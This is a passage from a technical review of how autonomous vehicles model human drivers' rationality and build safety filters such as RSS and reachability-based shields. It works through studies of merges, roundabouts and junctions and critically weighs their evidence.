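At β = 1 the solution is *y* ≈ 0.41 and *m* ≈ 0.32. In this model, "less rational" drivers choose more randomly and also allow for each other's randomness. The car is reluctant to merge partly because the driver might keep going by mistake.

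| Order of moves | Yields at β = 0.1 | Yields at β = 1 | Yields at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car commits first | 0.52 | 0.73 | Nearly 1 |
| Both choose at once | 0.50 | 0.41 | Several solutions |
| Driver commits first | 0.48 | 0.27 | Nearly 0 |

At β = 20, the equations for simultaneous choice have three solutions. In one, the car merges and the driver yields. In another, the driver keeps going and the car waits. In the third, both choose partly at random, and the driver yields about two times in three. So even when both drivers' rewards are known and both are known to be highly rational, a planner cannot use this model to predict who will go first.

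Sarkar and Czarnecki also use a simpler variant, Nash equilibrium with errors. Drivers in this model sometimes deviate from the equilibrium, and are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more utility. But they reason as if everyone will play the equilibrium exactly, whereas drivers in a quantal response equilibrium account for each other's mistakes.

### How well the models fit real traffic

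Leader-follower and simultaneous games imply different timing, which is visible in recorded traffic. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) examined 11,879 encounters from six datasets covering motorways, city streets, junctions and roundabouts. For each car, they looked for moments when its speed stayed, for at least 0.4 s, more than 0.3 m/s away from what its route alone would explain. They counted an encounter as simultaneous if all the changes came within 0.4 s of each other, and as sequential if one car clearly changed first.

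Depending on the dataset, 44–59% of merges were simultaneous and 34–48% were sequential. In the rest, only one car changed its speed. Of the 258 merges in the roundabout dataset, 51% were simultaneous and 45% were sequential, and the order stayed stable in 96% of the sequential ones. A planner that always treats the human as a follower therefore assumes a sequential merge, which describes fewer than half of these cases, and in some of those the human may be the leader.

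Timing is only indirect evidence of who was responding to whom, though. About 64% of the reactions that Li and colleagues detected came within 0.4 s, so an encounter they counted as simultaneous may include a quick reaction. Among cases in which the second car either reacted after the first car's change or had already begun to adjust before it, they found that it reacted afterwards in only about 41%.

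Khakpour and colleagues tested whether it helps to assume that drivers anticipate each other by comparing three versions of one driver model. In the game version, drivers pursue their own goals and anticipate each other's responses. In the independent version, drivers treat other cars' paths as fixed, much as the robot that freezes in a crowd does with people's paths. In the cooperative version, all drivers minimize one shared cost. None has a rationality parameter β, because the modelled drivers optimize exactly and differ only in their weights, preferred speeds and delays.

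The researchers then predicted the movements of the 819 vehicles from their starting positions, speeds and routes, using average settings from other drivers. They compared the results with a model that learned one reward for all drivers and with SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator based on fixed rules.

| Model | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Game | 7.45 m |
| Cooperative | 7.77 m |
| Independent | 7.78 m |
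| One learned reward for all drivers | 8.38 m |
| SUMO | 11.06 m |

The game version's error was lower than the independent version's by 0.47 m for drivers with another car nearby and by only 0.07 m for the others. We would expect this difference if drivers anticipate each other, but the overall error fell by about 4%. Most of the game version's remaining error was in timing, which decides who goes first at a merge, rather than in the path. This was partly because the recordings did not include the traffic signals.

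Other studies measured how randomly drivers act. Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models on drone footage of a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada, with 3,649 vehicles, 264 pedestrians and about 44,000 decision points. The models included level-0 drivers, mixtures of level-0 and level-1 drivers, and Nash equilibrium with errors, but not leader-follower games. Nash equilibrium with errors fitted best when the modelled drivers considered the extremes of what other cars might do as well as their typical paths. When the modelled drivers considered only one typical path per car, it predicted new decisions worse than all the others.

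The situation affected the results more than the choice of model did. In one of the best-fitting versions, the rationality parameter β averaged 28 for drivers preparing to turn left and 386 for drivers in the middle of a right turn, perhaps because a driver already turning has few options left. A planner that uses one β for a driver throughout an encounter will be too confident at some moments and too cautious at others.

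In *EvoQRE*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference of the same kind when they used a quantal response equilibrium to simulate traffic from the Waymo and nuPlan driving datasets. The best-fitting rationality parameter averaged 7.2 overall, about 9.1 for motorway merges and 5.4 for left turns across oncoming traffic. Fitting it separately to each type of situation improved predictions by 6% over a fixed value of 10. Simulated cars came within three seconds of a collision in 34% of scenarios when the parameter was 2, compared with 8% when it was 15.

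Pham and colleagues scored each simulator by how improbable real drivers' actions were under it, so a lower score is better. Their simulator, which uses a quantal response equilibrium, scored 2.83 bits per action, a level-k model scored 2.94, and a game with perfectly rational drivers scored 3.44. A generative model without game theory scored 2.87. The 0.04-bit gap between that model and their simulator is about as large as the variation between training runs. The results are good evidence against perfect rationality, but they barely distinguish a quantal response equilibrium from a model that imitates recorded traffic well.

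A driver's role may also matter. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025), which also uses quantal response, estimates a rationality parameter of 1.23 for human drivers in the active role and 1.87 for those in the passive role. If one option is worth one unit more than the other, active drivers choose it 77% of the time and passive drivers 87%. Automated cars were generally more predictable than human drivers. Lian and colleagues describe an earlier lane-change model in which drivers' randomness changes as they take longer to decide. It correctly predicted 91.5% of decisions in a set of recorded traffic. The parameter values in these studies range from about 1 to several hundred, but each study scales its rewards differently, so this range doesn't measure how much drivers differ.

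### β as model confidence

A low β can mean that a driver chooses badly or that the planner's assumptions about what the driver wants are wrong. Suppose a driver keeps going at a merge because a lorry is close behind and braking would be dangerous. A model that leaves out the lorry treats this sensible decision as a mistake. Sarkar and Czarnecki similarly note that, in their own results, an action counts as an error only relative to the reward they assumed, whose weights they set by hand.

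Fisac and colleagues therefore propose interpreting β as *model confidence*, a measure of how well the model explains what a person is doing. The planner keeps a probability for each of several values of β and updates these probabilities whenever it observes an action. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the observed action under that β, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

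In the merging example, suppose the planner starts with equal probabilities for β = 0.1, 1 and 20, and observes whether the driver begins to yield.

| | Before | After the driver yields | After the driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that β = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Probability that β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Probability that β = 20 | 0.33 | 0.44 | Nearly 0 |
| Predicted chance of yielding next | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

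One unexpected action practically rules out β = 20, while one expected action supports it only slightly. The unexpected action also lowers the expected reward for merging from 0.26 to −0.20, so the planner switches from merging to waiting.

But the predicted chance of yielding can't fall below 0.52 in this example, even if the driver keeps going at every step, because no positive β makes the worse action more likely than the better one. Low model confidence stops the planner from relying on the driver to yield, but to predict that the driver will keep going, the planner has to change the driver's assumed reward or role. Fisac and colleagues show how to update β together with other features of the model, and suggest driver types such as distracted, cautious and aggressive as one possible use. A driver may still behave in a way that none of the available types describes.

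The planner's estimates also have to adjust when people change their minds. In *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, a survey of 200 driver models, Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that methods that build on their previous estimate can be slow to discount old evidence. Fisac and colleagues address this by moving the probabilities slightly closer together between observations, so that recent actions carry more weight. They found that about ten values of β were enough, which keeps the calculation fast.

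### The quadcopter experiment

Fisac and colleagues developed the idea for a small quadcopter flying through a room where a person was walking. The planner modeled the person as heading directly for a known destination. It predicted where the person might be at each future moment and rejected any path point with more than a 1% chance of a collision. The predictions formed a narrow band along the expected route when model confidence was high and spread out in all directions when it was low.

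The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them next to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a planner that inferred β with two planners that kept it fixed, at 0.05 (low confidence) and at 10 (high confidence). There were three tests:

- In the first, people walked straight to a destination that the planner knew. All three planners were about equally safe and efficient.
- In the second, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the planner's model. The planner that inferred β generally kept further from the person than either of the others, and it also reached its goal sooner.
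- In the third, people walked to two known destinations and then back to their starting point, which the planner did not have on its list of destinations. All three planners kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β finished several seconds faster.

A planner can gain both safety and speed by adjusting its confidence in its predictions, because any fixed value is wrong part of the time. A quadcopter with high confidence stays on course when the person steps out of the predicted path, while one with low confidence takes long detours around someone who is walking as expected.

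The idea came from these tests, but they are not evidence about driving. The quadcopter flew at no more than 0.25 m/s, and the people walked at about 1 m/s. The planner assumed that people would not react to the quadcopter, and those in a replayed recording couldn't. At a merge, the planner has to predict the driver's reaction, so Tian and colleagues had to test the idea again with cars when they used β to resize a filter's unsafe set.

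## Filters that rule out some driver behaviour in advance

A worst-case filter blocks many safe merges, and a filter that relies on a model of another driver's rationality can fail when the model is wrong. Engineers can instead decide in advance which driver behaviour the filter must handle and exclude the rest. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) shows that many seemingly unrelated safety rules can be expressed using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, each with different assumptions about other road users.

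### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the premise that absolute safety is impossible. A car surrounded by other vehicles cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and the only way to avoid being surrounded is to stay parked. Human drivers manage by making reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. The researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned such assumptions into formulas called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

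For one car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

or zero if this is negative. The symbols mean the following:

- v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time.
- b₁ is the least that the rear car brakes after the response time.
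- b₂ is the most that the front car brakes.

This extends the earlier braking example to cover a rear car that may still be speeding up when the front car starts to brake. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, and the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², allowing the rear car to accelerate at 2 m/s² raises the required gap from 18.3 m to 22.0 m. The formula assumes that b₂ is larger than b₁, because subtracting stopping distances can otherwise fail, as it did in the earlier example.

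When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b₁ or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of this result for movement along a lane.

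The researchers acknowledge that raising the limit b₂ covers more real braking but makes the car more defensive. With no limit, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which in the example means a gap of 47 m. The researchers want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others.

At a merge, the human may be behind the autonomous car. RSS lets a car without right of way pull in as long as the driver with right of way can stop in time. Suppose the autonomous car pulls in at 10 m/s in front of a human approaching at 15 m/s. Assume the human responds within one second without speeding up, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and that the autonomous car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 36.9 m. If the human might brake at only 2 m/s², the minimum gap becomes 65 m, and it grows without limit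 as the human's assumed minimum braking approaches zero.

The merge depends on assuming that the driver behind will brake at least a minimum amount. A driver who is looking at a phone can violate this assumption by doing nothing, whereas the front driver in the car-following example has to do something unusual to exceed the assumed limit on braking.

RSS also assigns responsibility for crashes. Each car has its own proper response, and if two cars collide, the one that did not carry out its response is at fault. If a front car brakes at 9 m/s² when the limit is 8 m/s² and the car behind hits it, the front car is to blame, although the usual rule of thumb blames the driver behind.

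### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Regulators have set few of these values, but the industry has agreed on which ones a developer needs. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in common driving situations. IEEE's overview of the standard (2022) defines *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition excludes behaviour that a car's engine and brakes allow but drivers practically never show.

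The developer has to assume a maximum braking rate for a vehicle in front, and a maximum acceleration, maximum response time and minimum braking rate for a vehicle behind. The standard leaves the numbers to the developer. When the working group wrote its overview, it knew of very few regulations that contained such assumptions. One was a German rule that developers may assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the following example, that limit would increase the gap from 22 m to 27 m.

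The 2022 version is still active. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the amendment's approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing values. IEEE's working group excludes prediction and sensing errors from the standard's scope and says that following the standard does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

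Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, show how hard it is to set the limits for such a filter. They used almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each type of road user and situation, they took the largest value in the recording as the limit. Across 2,832 encounters, vehicles passing alongside another car moved sideways at up to 0.31 m/s. For cyclists, the maximum was zero, from only 73 encounters. A filter with this limit would wrongly assume that cyclists never drift sideways. A longer recording can only raise a maximum, so limits from a short one will tend to be too narrow.

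### Assuming only that the driver has a way out

RSS needs a separate set of rules for each kind of road layout. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, consider this impractical for open roads and ask the designer for less. The designer chooses a backup action for the autonomous car, such as braking in a straight line, and a set of backup actions for the human, such as braking at some minimum rate while steering within a certain range. The filter then assumes three things about the driver:

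- The driver puts avoiding a collision above every other goal.
- The driver allows for the possibility that the autonomous car will take its backup action.
- When the driver has no other way to be sure of avoiding a collision, they take one of the human backup actions.

Otherwise the driver can do anything. The researchers call the result *safety modulo fault*, meaning safety as long as the driver acts as assumed.

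The filter works much like the model predictive shielding described earlier, but it calculates a region containing everywhere the human's car could go with any mixture of the human backup actions, rather than following one predicted path. The planner keeps control only if the cars cannot touch and both come to rest within a fixed number of steps. Inala and colleagues prove that a car that starts from rest and uses this filter never collides with a driver who meets the three assumptions.

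They tested the filter in simulations of a merge, a crossing and a left turn across oncoming traffic. They used a deliberately reckless planner that drove to its goal as fast as possible and ignored everyone else. They ran it with and without the filter and compared both versions with a more careful planner, which predicted that each human would keep the same speed and direction and had a large penalty for collisions.

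With simulated humans, the filtered planner had no collisions in 100 runs. It took only slightly longer than the reckless planner alone and was much faster than the careful planner, which still had some collisions. With 18 real people, who controlled the human's car with a keyboard, the filtered planner was again much faster than the careful one but somewhat less safe, so it must have had some unsafe runs.

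The tuning probably explains much of this. Inala and colleagues made the filter as aggressive as they could while keeping it safe with the simulated humans, who followed a formula that pushes them away from obstacles. They told the real participants to try to reach their goal first, but to put safety above everything else. People in a race may brake later or less than the filter expects. The researchers suggest that more cautious settings would restore safety, which is plausible, but they did not test this or measure how much time those settings would add.

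If the backup action is braking to a stop, the car can end up in the middle of a junction, so in another simulation the backup was to drive clear of the junction before stopping. The car then never stopped in the junction, but it took slightly longer to reach its goal. It avoided all collisions with simulated humans with either backup action.

### Smaller bounds for each situation

One set of limits for all traffic has to be wide enough for the most unpredictable situation. A driver following a lane and a driver turning left are likely to use different controls, so a filter can have separate control bounds for each *driving mode*. An earlier filter does this by predicting the human's path, assigning it to a mode such as turning left, and looking up an unsafe set that engineers calculated for that mode in advance.

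In *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021), Tian, Li and colleagues point out that such a prediction ignores how the driver responds to the autonomous car's plan. Their filter assumes that the driver stays close to the predicted path and reacts mainly by changing speed. It considers 200 acceleration patterns over the next two seconds, each with a precomputed unsafe set.

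Engineers fix the list of possible behaviour patterns in advance. During the drive, the filter estimates whether the human is acting as a leader or a follower, and uses this to give each pattern a probability. It then selects the most likely patterns, enough to account for at least 90% of the probability, and guards against those by combining their unsafe sets.

The researchers replayed 15 recorded encounters between pairs of cars at a roundabout, treating one car in each pair as autonomous. None of the encounters was dangerous, so every override was unnecessary.

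| Filter | Encounters with an override |
|---|---|
| Worst-case | 15 of 15 |
| Separate bounds for each driving mode | 9 of 15 |
| Negotiation-aware | 4 of 15 |

In one encounter, the human was giving way and stopped 6 m from the autonomous car. The first two filters stopped the autonomous car anyway, while the negotiation-aware filter let it continue.

Tian and colleagues conclude that their method reduces conservatism without making the filter worse at checking safety. The results fit the first claim, though they come from only 15 encounters. The second claim has little support, because a filter that never intervened would have scored a perfect zero in this test. To measure how much the smaller bounds reduce safety, the researchers would have needed encounters in which the human did not give way. The 90% threshold is a particular concern because the filter drops the least likely patterns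 first, and hard acceleration towards a merging car is both unlikely and dangerous.

### Learning the bounds from safe driving

Engineers can also fit the limits to recordings instead of taking the largest recorded value. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) assume that sensible drivers stay out of situations where they can no longer avoid a crash. Recordings should then show how quickly drivers let their safety margin shrink. A control barrier function limits this rate, so the researchers fitted one to recorded motorway driving, making the limit as tight as possible while still allowing almost everything the drivers did.

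The resulting control bounds depend on where the cars are. The filter allows for nearly any action by a driver with plenty of room, but it rules out a driver just behind the autonomous car accelerating hard into it. The researchers then calculated the unsafe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The calculation still assumes that the other driver is trying to cause a collision, but only with actions that leave the autonomous car some way to stay within the learned limit.

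They compared this with the worst-case set and two simpler assumptions, for speeds of 15–30 m/s and a two-second time horizon. The percentages are shares of all combinations of position, speed and heading they checked.

| Assumption | Unsafe in total | Unsafe in the worst case but allowed here | Safe in the worst case but blocked here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10.92% | – | – |
| Learned bounds | 9.77% | 1.30% | 0.15% |
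| Both cars brake fully | 11.92% | 1.52% | 2.52% |
| Both cars keep their speed and direction | 12.22% | 1.49% | 2.79% |

Filters based on the simpler assumptions block some states that even the worst-case filter allows, because those assumptions also fix what the autonomous car does. If the car is assumed only to brake in a straight line, the filter blocks states that the car could escape by steering. The learned bounds avoid most of this problem. Their unsafe set is also narrower because they assume that cars in the next lane will mostly stay there, which matters for the lane-swap problem described earlier.

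However, the improvement was hard to find in real traffic. The researchers calculated the safety value V for recorded cars on a motorway in Los Angeles, where no collisions occurred. The lowest value was −0.38 with worst-case bounds and −0.37 with learned bounds, and the fifth-percentile values were 0.24 and 0.23. The two methods differed more in comfortable situations, where no filter would intervene. These figures give no sign that the learned bounds would have prevented many overrides. The study did not put the filter in control of a car, so it did not measure reward or collisions.

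The assumption that both cars brake fully never gave a value below 0.13, so a filter based on it would never have intervened. In a poster for the paper, Leung and colleagues describe that assumption as over-optimistic. But the recordings contain no collisions, so they cannot establish that the assumption is over-optimistic or that the learned bounds are wide enough. The method learns from people who drove safely, so the data lack the drivers a filter most needs to handle.

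### When a driver exceeds the limit

All these methods reduce overrides by narrowing the bounds on the other driver's controls. If the autonomous car's own options stay the same, this can shrink the unsafe set but never enlarge it, whoever is driving the other car. The filter is based on the same favourable assumptions for a distracted driver as for an attentive one.

A driver who exceeds the limit does not always cause a crash, because the other assumptions may leave some slack. In the following example, the RSS gap of 22 m includes room for the autonomous car to speed up during its response time. If it holds its speed instead, the human can brake at up to about 9.4 m/s² without a collision, although the proof only covers braking up to the limit of 8 m/s². At 10 m/s², the autonomous car hits the human's car at 4 m/s.

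RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is about to cause, if it can do so without causing another. The car looks for an escape by assuming that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking at their current rate. In the merging example, a human who never brakes closes the 36.9 m gap at 5 m/s and would reach the autonomous car in about seven seconds. If the road ahead is empty, the autonomous car can speed up. If it is already too close to a queue ahead, the rule does not allow it to accelerate, so it cannot escape unless it can move sideways.

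Fault gives courts a consistent way to judge a crash and gives manufacturers a standard they can meet without controlling everyone else on the road. But a filter based on fault may let a crash happen if the car would not be to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a crossing. The car can drive past at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the pedestrian is injured but the car is not responsible. Most drivers would also keep their speed, and slowing for every pedestrian on a pavement would bring traffic to a halt. Inala and colleagues say that their use of "fault" does not blame the human, and they make the designer responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers will meet.

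To judge whether a limit is good enough, the designer needs to know how often drivers exceed it and how often a crash follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one death per billion hours of driving. They reject test driving as proof of safety because it would take about a billion hours, and RSS was supposed to avoid this difficulty by using a mathematical proof instead. But the proof removes the need for that test only if drivers stay within the limits. If the target includes deaths in crashes that other drivers cause, showing that drivers exceed the limits rarely enough could take a similar amount of data.

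## Filters that adjust to how well the driver fits the model

Tian and colleagues' filter for the roundabout merge recalculates the control bounds during the drive. It guards against a narrow range of actions while the human behaves as a game-theoretic model predicts, but if the model explains the human's behaviour badly, the range widens until the filter is close to a worst-case one.

### From observed driving to an unsafe set

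At the start, it is uncertain whether the human is a leader or a follower, and how closely the human will stick to either role. The filter keeps a probability for each combination of role and rationality parameter β, which here measures model confidence. With two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), there are six combinations.

To update these probabilities, the filter uses what both cars did over the last two seconds. It compares the human's actual trajectory with a set of others the human could have followed, each a smooth sequence of accelerations and steering movements. A reward function scores every trajectory for speed, comfort, lane keeping, progress and avoiding a collision. As in the Boltzmann model, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β × its reward). If the human is a follower, the reward depends on the path the autonomous car took. If the human is a leader,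 it depends on the autonomous car's best reply to the human's trajectory. Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities:

b′(role, β) ∝ P(observed trajectory | role, β) × b(role, β)

Here b is the probability before the observation, b′ is the probability after it, and ∝ means the filter rescales the six results so they add up to 1.

The earlier merging example shows the effect on a small scale. At β = 1, the driver yields with probability 0.73 as a follower and 0.27 as a leader. Suppose all six combinations start out equally likely, and the driver keeps going at the first observation and yields at the second.

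| | Before | After the driver keeps going | After the driver then yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, β = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Follower, β = 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Follower, β = 20 | 0.17 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| Leader, β = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Leader, β = 1 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Leader, β = 20 | 0.17 | 0.33 | Nearly 0 |
| Predicted chance of yielding next | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

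When the example allowed only followers, the predicted chance of yielding could never fall below 0.52, however often the driver kept going. With both roles, it drops to 0.30 after one observation, because a rational leader would keep going. The driver then yields, which fits neither role, since a rational leader would not have yielded and a rational follower would have done so at once. This practically rules out both combinations with β = 20, leaving low confidence in the model for either role.

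The filter next predicts the coming two seconds by averaging the predictions of the six combinations, weighted by their probabilities. It discards every trajectory whose average probability is 0.001 or less. The lowest and highest acceleration and the lowest and highest turning rate anywhere in the remaining trajectories become the new control bounds. Unsafe sets take too long to calculate on the road, so Tian and colleagues calculated a collection of them in advance, and the filter looks up the one for the current bounds.

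Suppose the human is approaching from behind. If none of the remaining trajectories accelerates harder than 0.5 m/s², the human can travel at most 1 m farther in two seconds than at a steady speed. If the bounds allow 3 m/s², the human can travel up to 6 m farther, so the unsafe area in front of the human's car is longer.

Taking the extremes over the whole two seconds makes the bounds wider than necessary. If every likely trajectory brakes first and speeds up later, the bounds still allow the human to speed up immediately. Tian and colleagues accept this as extra protection against small errors in the predicted timing.

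The two-second horizon makes the filter less cautious. In the earlier braking example, where the human can brake at 8 m/s², the cars come closest after almost four seconds. A filter that checked only the first two seconds would require a gap of 9.3 m instead of 18.3 m. A car can stop within about two seconds at roundabout speeds, but not at motorway speeds.

The planner does not use the filter's estimates and keeps β fixed, so the filter may detect a leader while the planner still predicts a follower who will give way.

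### Why the filter needs a cut-off

Without a cut-off, this filter would always be a worst-case filter. At any finite β, the Boltzmann model gives every trajectory some probability, however bad it is for the driver, so the filter would have to guard against all of them.

The cut-off of 0.001 applies to each trajectory separately, so its effect depends on the number of trajectories. If the model has no predictive power and all trajectories are equally likely, each of 500 trajectories has a probability of 0.002, and the filter keeps them all. With 1,000 or more, every trajectory is at or below the cut-off, so the rule, applied literally, would discard them all, even though the filter should keep every trajectory in this case.

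The number of trajectories also determines how much doubt it takes to widen the bounds. Suppose there are 200 trajectories, and one of them, a hard acceleration, has a probability of about 0.005 under combinations with β = 0.1 and is practically impossible under all others. The filter restores that trajectory once the combined probability of the β = 0.1 combinations exceeds 0.2. With 500 trajectories, the combined probability would have to exceed 0.5.

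Driving is also not completely random at β = 0.1. With 500 trajectories, the filter would discard one that earns the driver about 7 units less reward than a typical trajectory. The modelled driver loses reward by crashing, so trajectories that lead to a collision are among the first discarded. The method of setting the bounds partly compensates for this, because a single remaining trajectory with hard acceleration is enough to restore the full range of acceleration, even if the filter has discarded many similar ones.

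### Results with three kinds of driver

Tian and colleagues compared this filter with a worst-case filter in two simulated scenarios, the roundabout merge and a lane change on a motorway. They did 20 runs for each combination of scenario and driver, using three types of driver. The modelled driver plays the leader-follower game rationally, the noisy driver plays it imperfectly, and the unmodelled driver ignores the autonomous car and holds the controls constant.

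| Scenario | Simulated driver | Override rate, worst-case filter | Override rate, adjusting filter | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout | Unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Motorway | Modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Motorway | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Motorway | Unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

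No collisions occurred with either filter. The adjusting filter intervened far less than the worst-case filter when the driver followed the model, and about as often when the driver did not. The researchers intended this, because narrower bounds aren't justified for a driver the model doesn't describe.

The modelled and noisy drivers follow the same kind of game that the filter uses to interpret them, so those tests favour the filter. Real drivers may fit neither role well even when they are paying attention, in which case the gain in reward would be smaller.

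Having no collisions in 20 runs also doesn't show that the collision rate is low. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 20 runs without a collision is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%. Each condition's result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to about 14%. Pooling all six conditions gives 120 runs and lowers the limit to about 2.5%, but it mixes drivers who may carry very different risks. Showing with the same confidence that the rate in one condition is below 1% would take 299 runs without a collision.

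The override rates, 23.3 for the worst-case filter and 4.7 for the adjusting filter, could be time steps or percentages. Tian and colleagues describe the drop as roughly 20% fewer activations, which fits a difference of 18.6 percentage points but not an 80% drop in time steps. In either case, the adjusting filter was active about a fifth as much as the worst-case filter.

The researchers did not run the planner without a filter, so the gains in reward don't show how much the remaining overrides cost.

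### Removing one part of the filter at a time

The filter combines a model in which drivers respond to each other with a check on how well that model fits the driver. Tian and colleagues tested two other versions at the roundabout, each with one of these parts removed.

The version without the check still inferred the driver's role but assumed that the driver fit the model. Its collision rate with the unmodelled driver was the 25% described earlier, presumably 5 collisions in 20 runs, while the complete filter had none.

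If the two versions were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 5% of such experiments. The difference alone is therefore not conclusive, but the cause of the failure is clear. In the run that Tian and colleagues illustrate, the estimated bounds did not include what the driver was actually doing. The resulting unsafe set was smaller than one based on the driver's true movements, so the filter could not guarantee safety.

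The second version kept the check but used a model of a driver who ignores the autonomous car. With a cooperative driver, its override rate was 24.7, slightly above the worst-case filter's 23.3. The complete filter earned 29.18% more reward. When the driver made room for the autonomous car, the simpler model could not predict this, so confidence stayed low and the bounds stayed wide. A filter that measures confidence therefore still needs a good model, or it will treat cooperation as unpredictable behaviour.

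Each version was tested with only one kind of driver. The collision result comes from a driver who ignored the autonomous car completely, so it doesn't measure the risk of skipping the check when the driver is merely noisy.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Tian and colleagues also took 200 recorded encounters between pairs of cars, treated one car in each pair as autonomous, and calculated the unsafe sets while replaying both cars' movements. For comparison, they calculated the smallest unsafe set from the controls the human actually used over the following two seconds, which no filter on the road could know in advance.

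The adjusting filter's unsafe sets were much closer in size to the smallest set than the worst-case sets were, and the filter classified fewer encounters as unsafe. Human drivers still entered its unsafe set in some encounters, and even entered the smallest set. The researchers attribute this to how they set the bounds and to the assumption that the other driver is trying to cause a collision with whatever controls remain.

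Tian and colleagues infer that the adjusting filter keeps its safety from the fact that its sets were larger on average than the smallest set. This does not follow, because a set can be larger on average and still be too small at a critical moment, or cover the wrong area. The replay is better evidence that the filter would intervene less in ordinary traffic. It could not measure reward either, because the recorded drivers could not react to an override.

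### Adjusting the unsafe set continuously

Precalculated unsafe sets work when there are few possible bounds, but modern prediction programs produce a different range of likely actions at every moment, depending on the road layout, traffic signals and nearby cars' movements. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) apply model confidence to one such predictor, a neural network called Trajectron++.

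The network predicts a mean and a variance for the driver's acceleration and steering. Nakamura and Bansal divide the variance by β, which lies between 0.03 and 1. At full confidence (β = 1), the prediction is unchanged. At the lowest confidence, the standard deviation is about 5.8 times as large. In this version, β is unrelated to rationality because the network does not assign the driver any goals.

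The update uses Bayes' rule as before, but with only two candidate values of β, the highest and the lowest. The filter sets β to their probability-weighted average, which can be any value in between. Like the filter of Fisac and colleagues, it reduces the weight of old evidence so that confidence can recover when the predictions improve.

Nakamura and Bansal replace the backward calculation with forward reachability, which maps everywhere the human's car could go in the next three seconds. To make this fast enough, they treat the control bounds as extra numbers in the state, alongside the human's position, heading and speed. A neural network learns in advance to compute the map from all 14 numbers in the state. During the drive, checking for a possible collision takes about 4 milliseconds.

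The method was tested on two scenes from the nuScenes dataset in which the predictor fails. In both, the autonomous car approaches a junction at 21 m/s and either keeps its speed or brakes.

| Scene | Danger detected with β | Danger detected without β |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes a U-turn from the right-hand lane | 52.5 m before the stop line | 10.5 m before |
| Human passes a stop sign too early | 47.8 m before | 5.8 m before |

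The method gained about two seconds in each scene, which let the car stop before the line at a firm but manageable 4–5 m/s². Without it, the car braked as hard as it could, at 10 m/s², and still hit the human's car. Stopping from 21 m/s at that rate takes 22 m, so the car was bound to end up in the junction.

The stop-sign scene also shows how a sophisticated predictor can go wrong. The other cars stayed behind the line, so the network predicted that the human would too. When the human moved forward, confidence fell immediately.

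The researchers picked these two examples because the predictor performs poorly in them. They adjusted the lowest value of β by hand until the car was safe in both without being overly cautious, so they tuned and tested the car on the same scenes. They did not measure how often a drop in confidence would make the car brake unnecessarily.

At every level of confidence, the bounds also contain only the middle 7.5% of the adjusted distribution for each control. Even at the lowest confidence, that range covers about 41% of the network's original distribution. The predicted area can still be large because the method lets the human use any control within the bounds for three seconds. But a driver who brakes or turns sharply may leave it.

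### Learning the bounds directly from the driver

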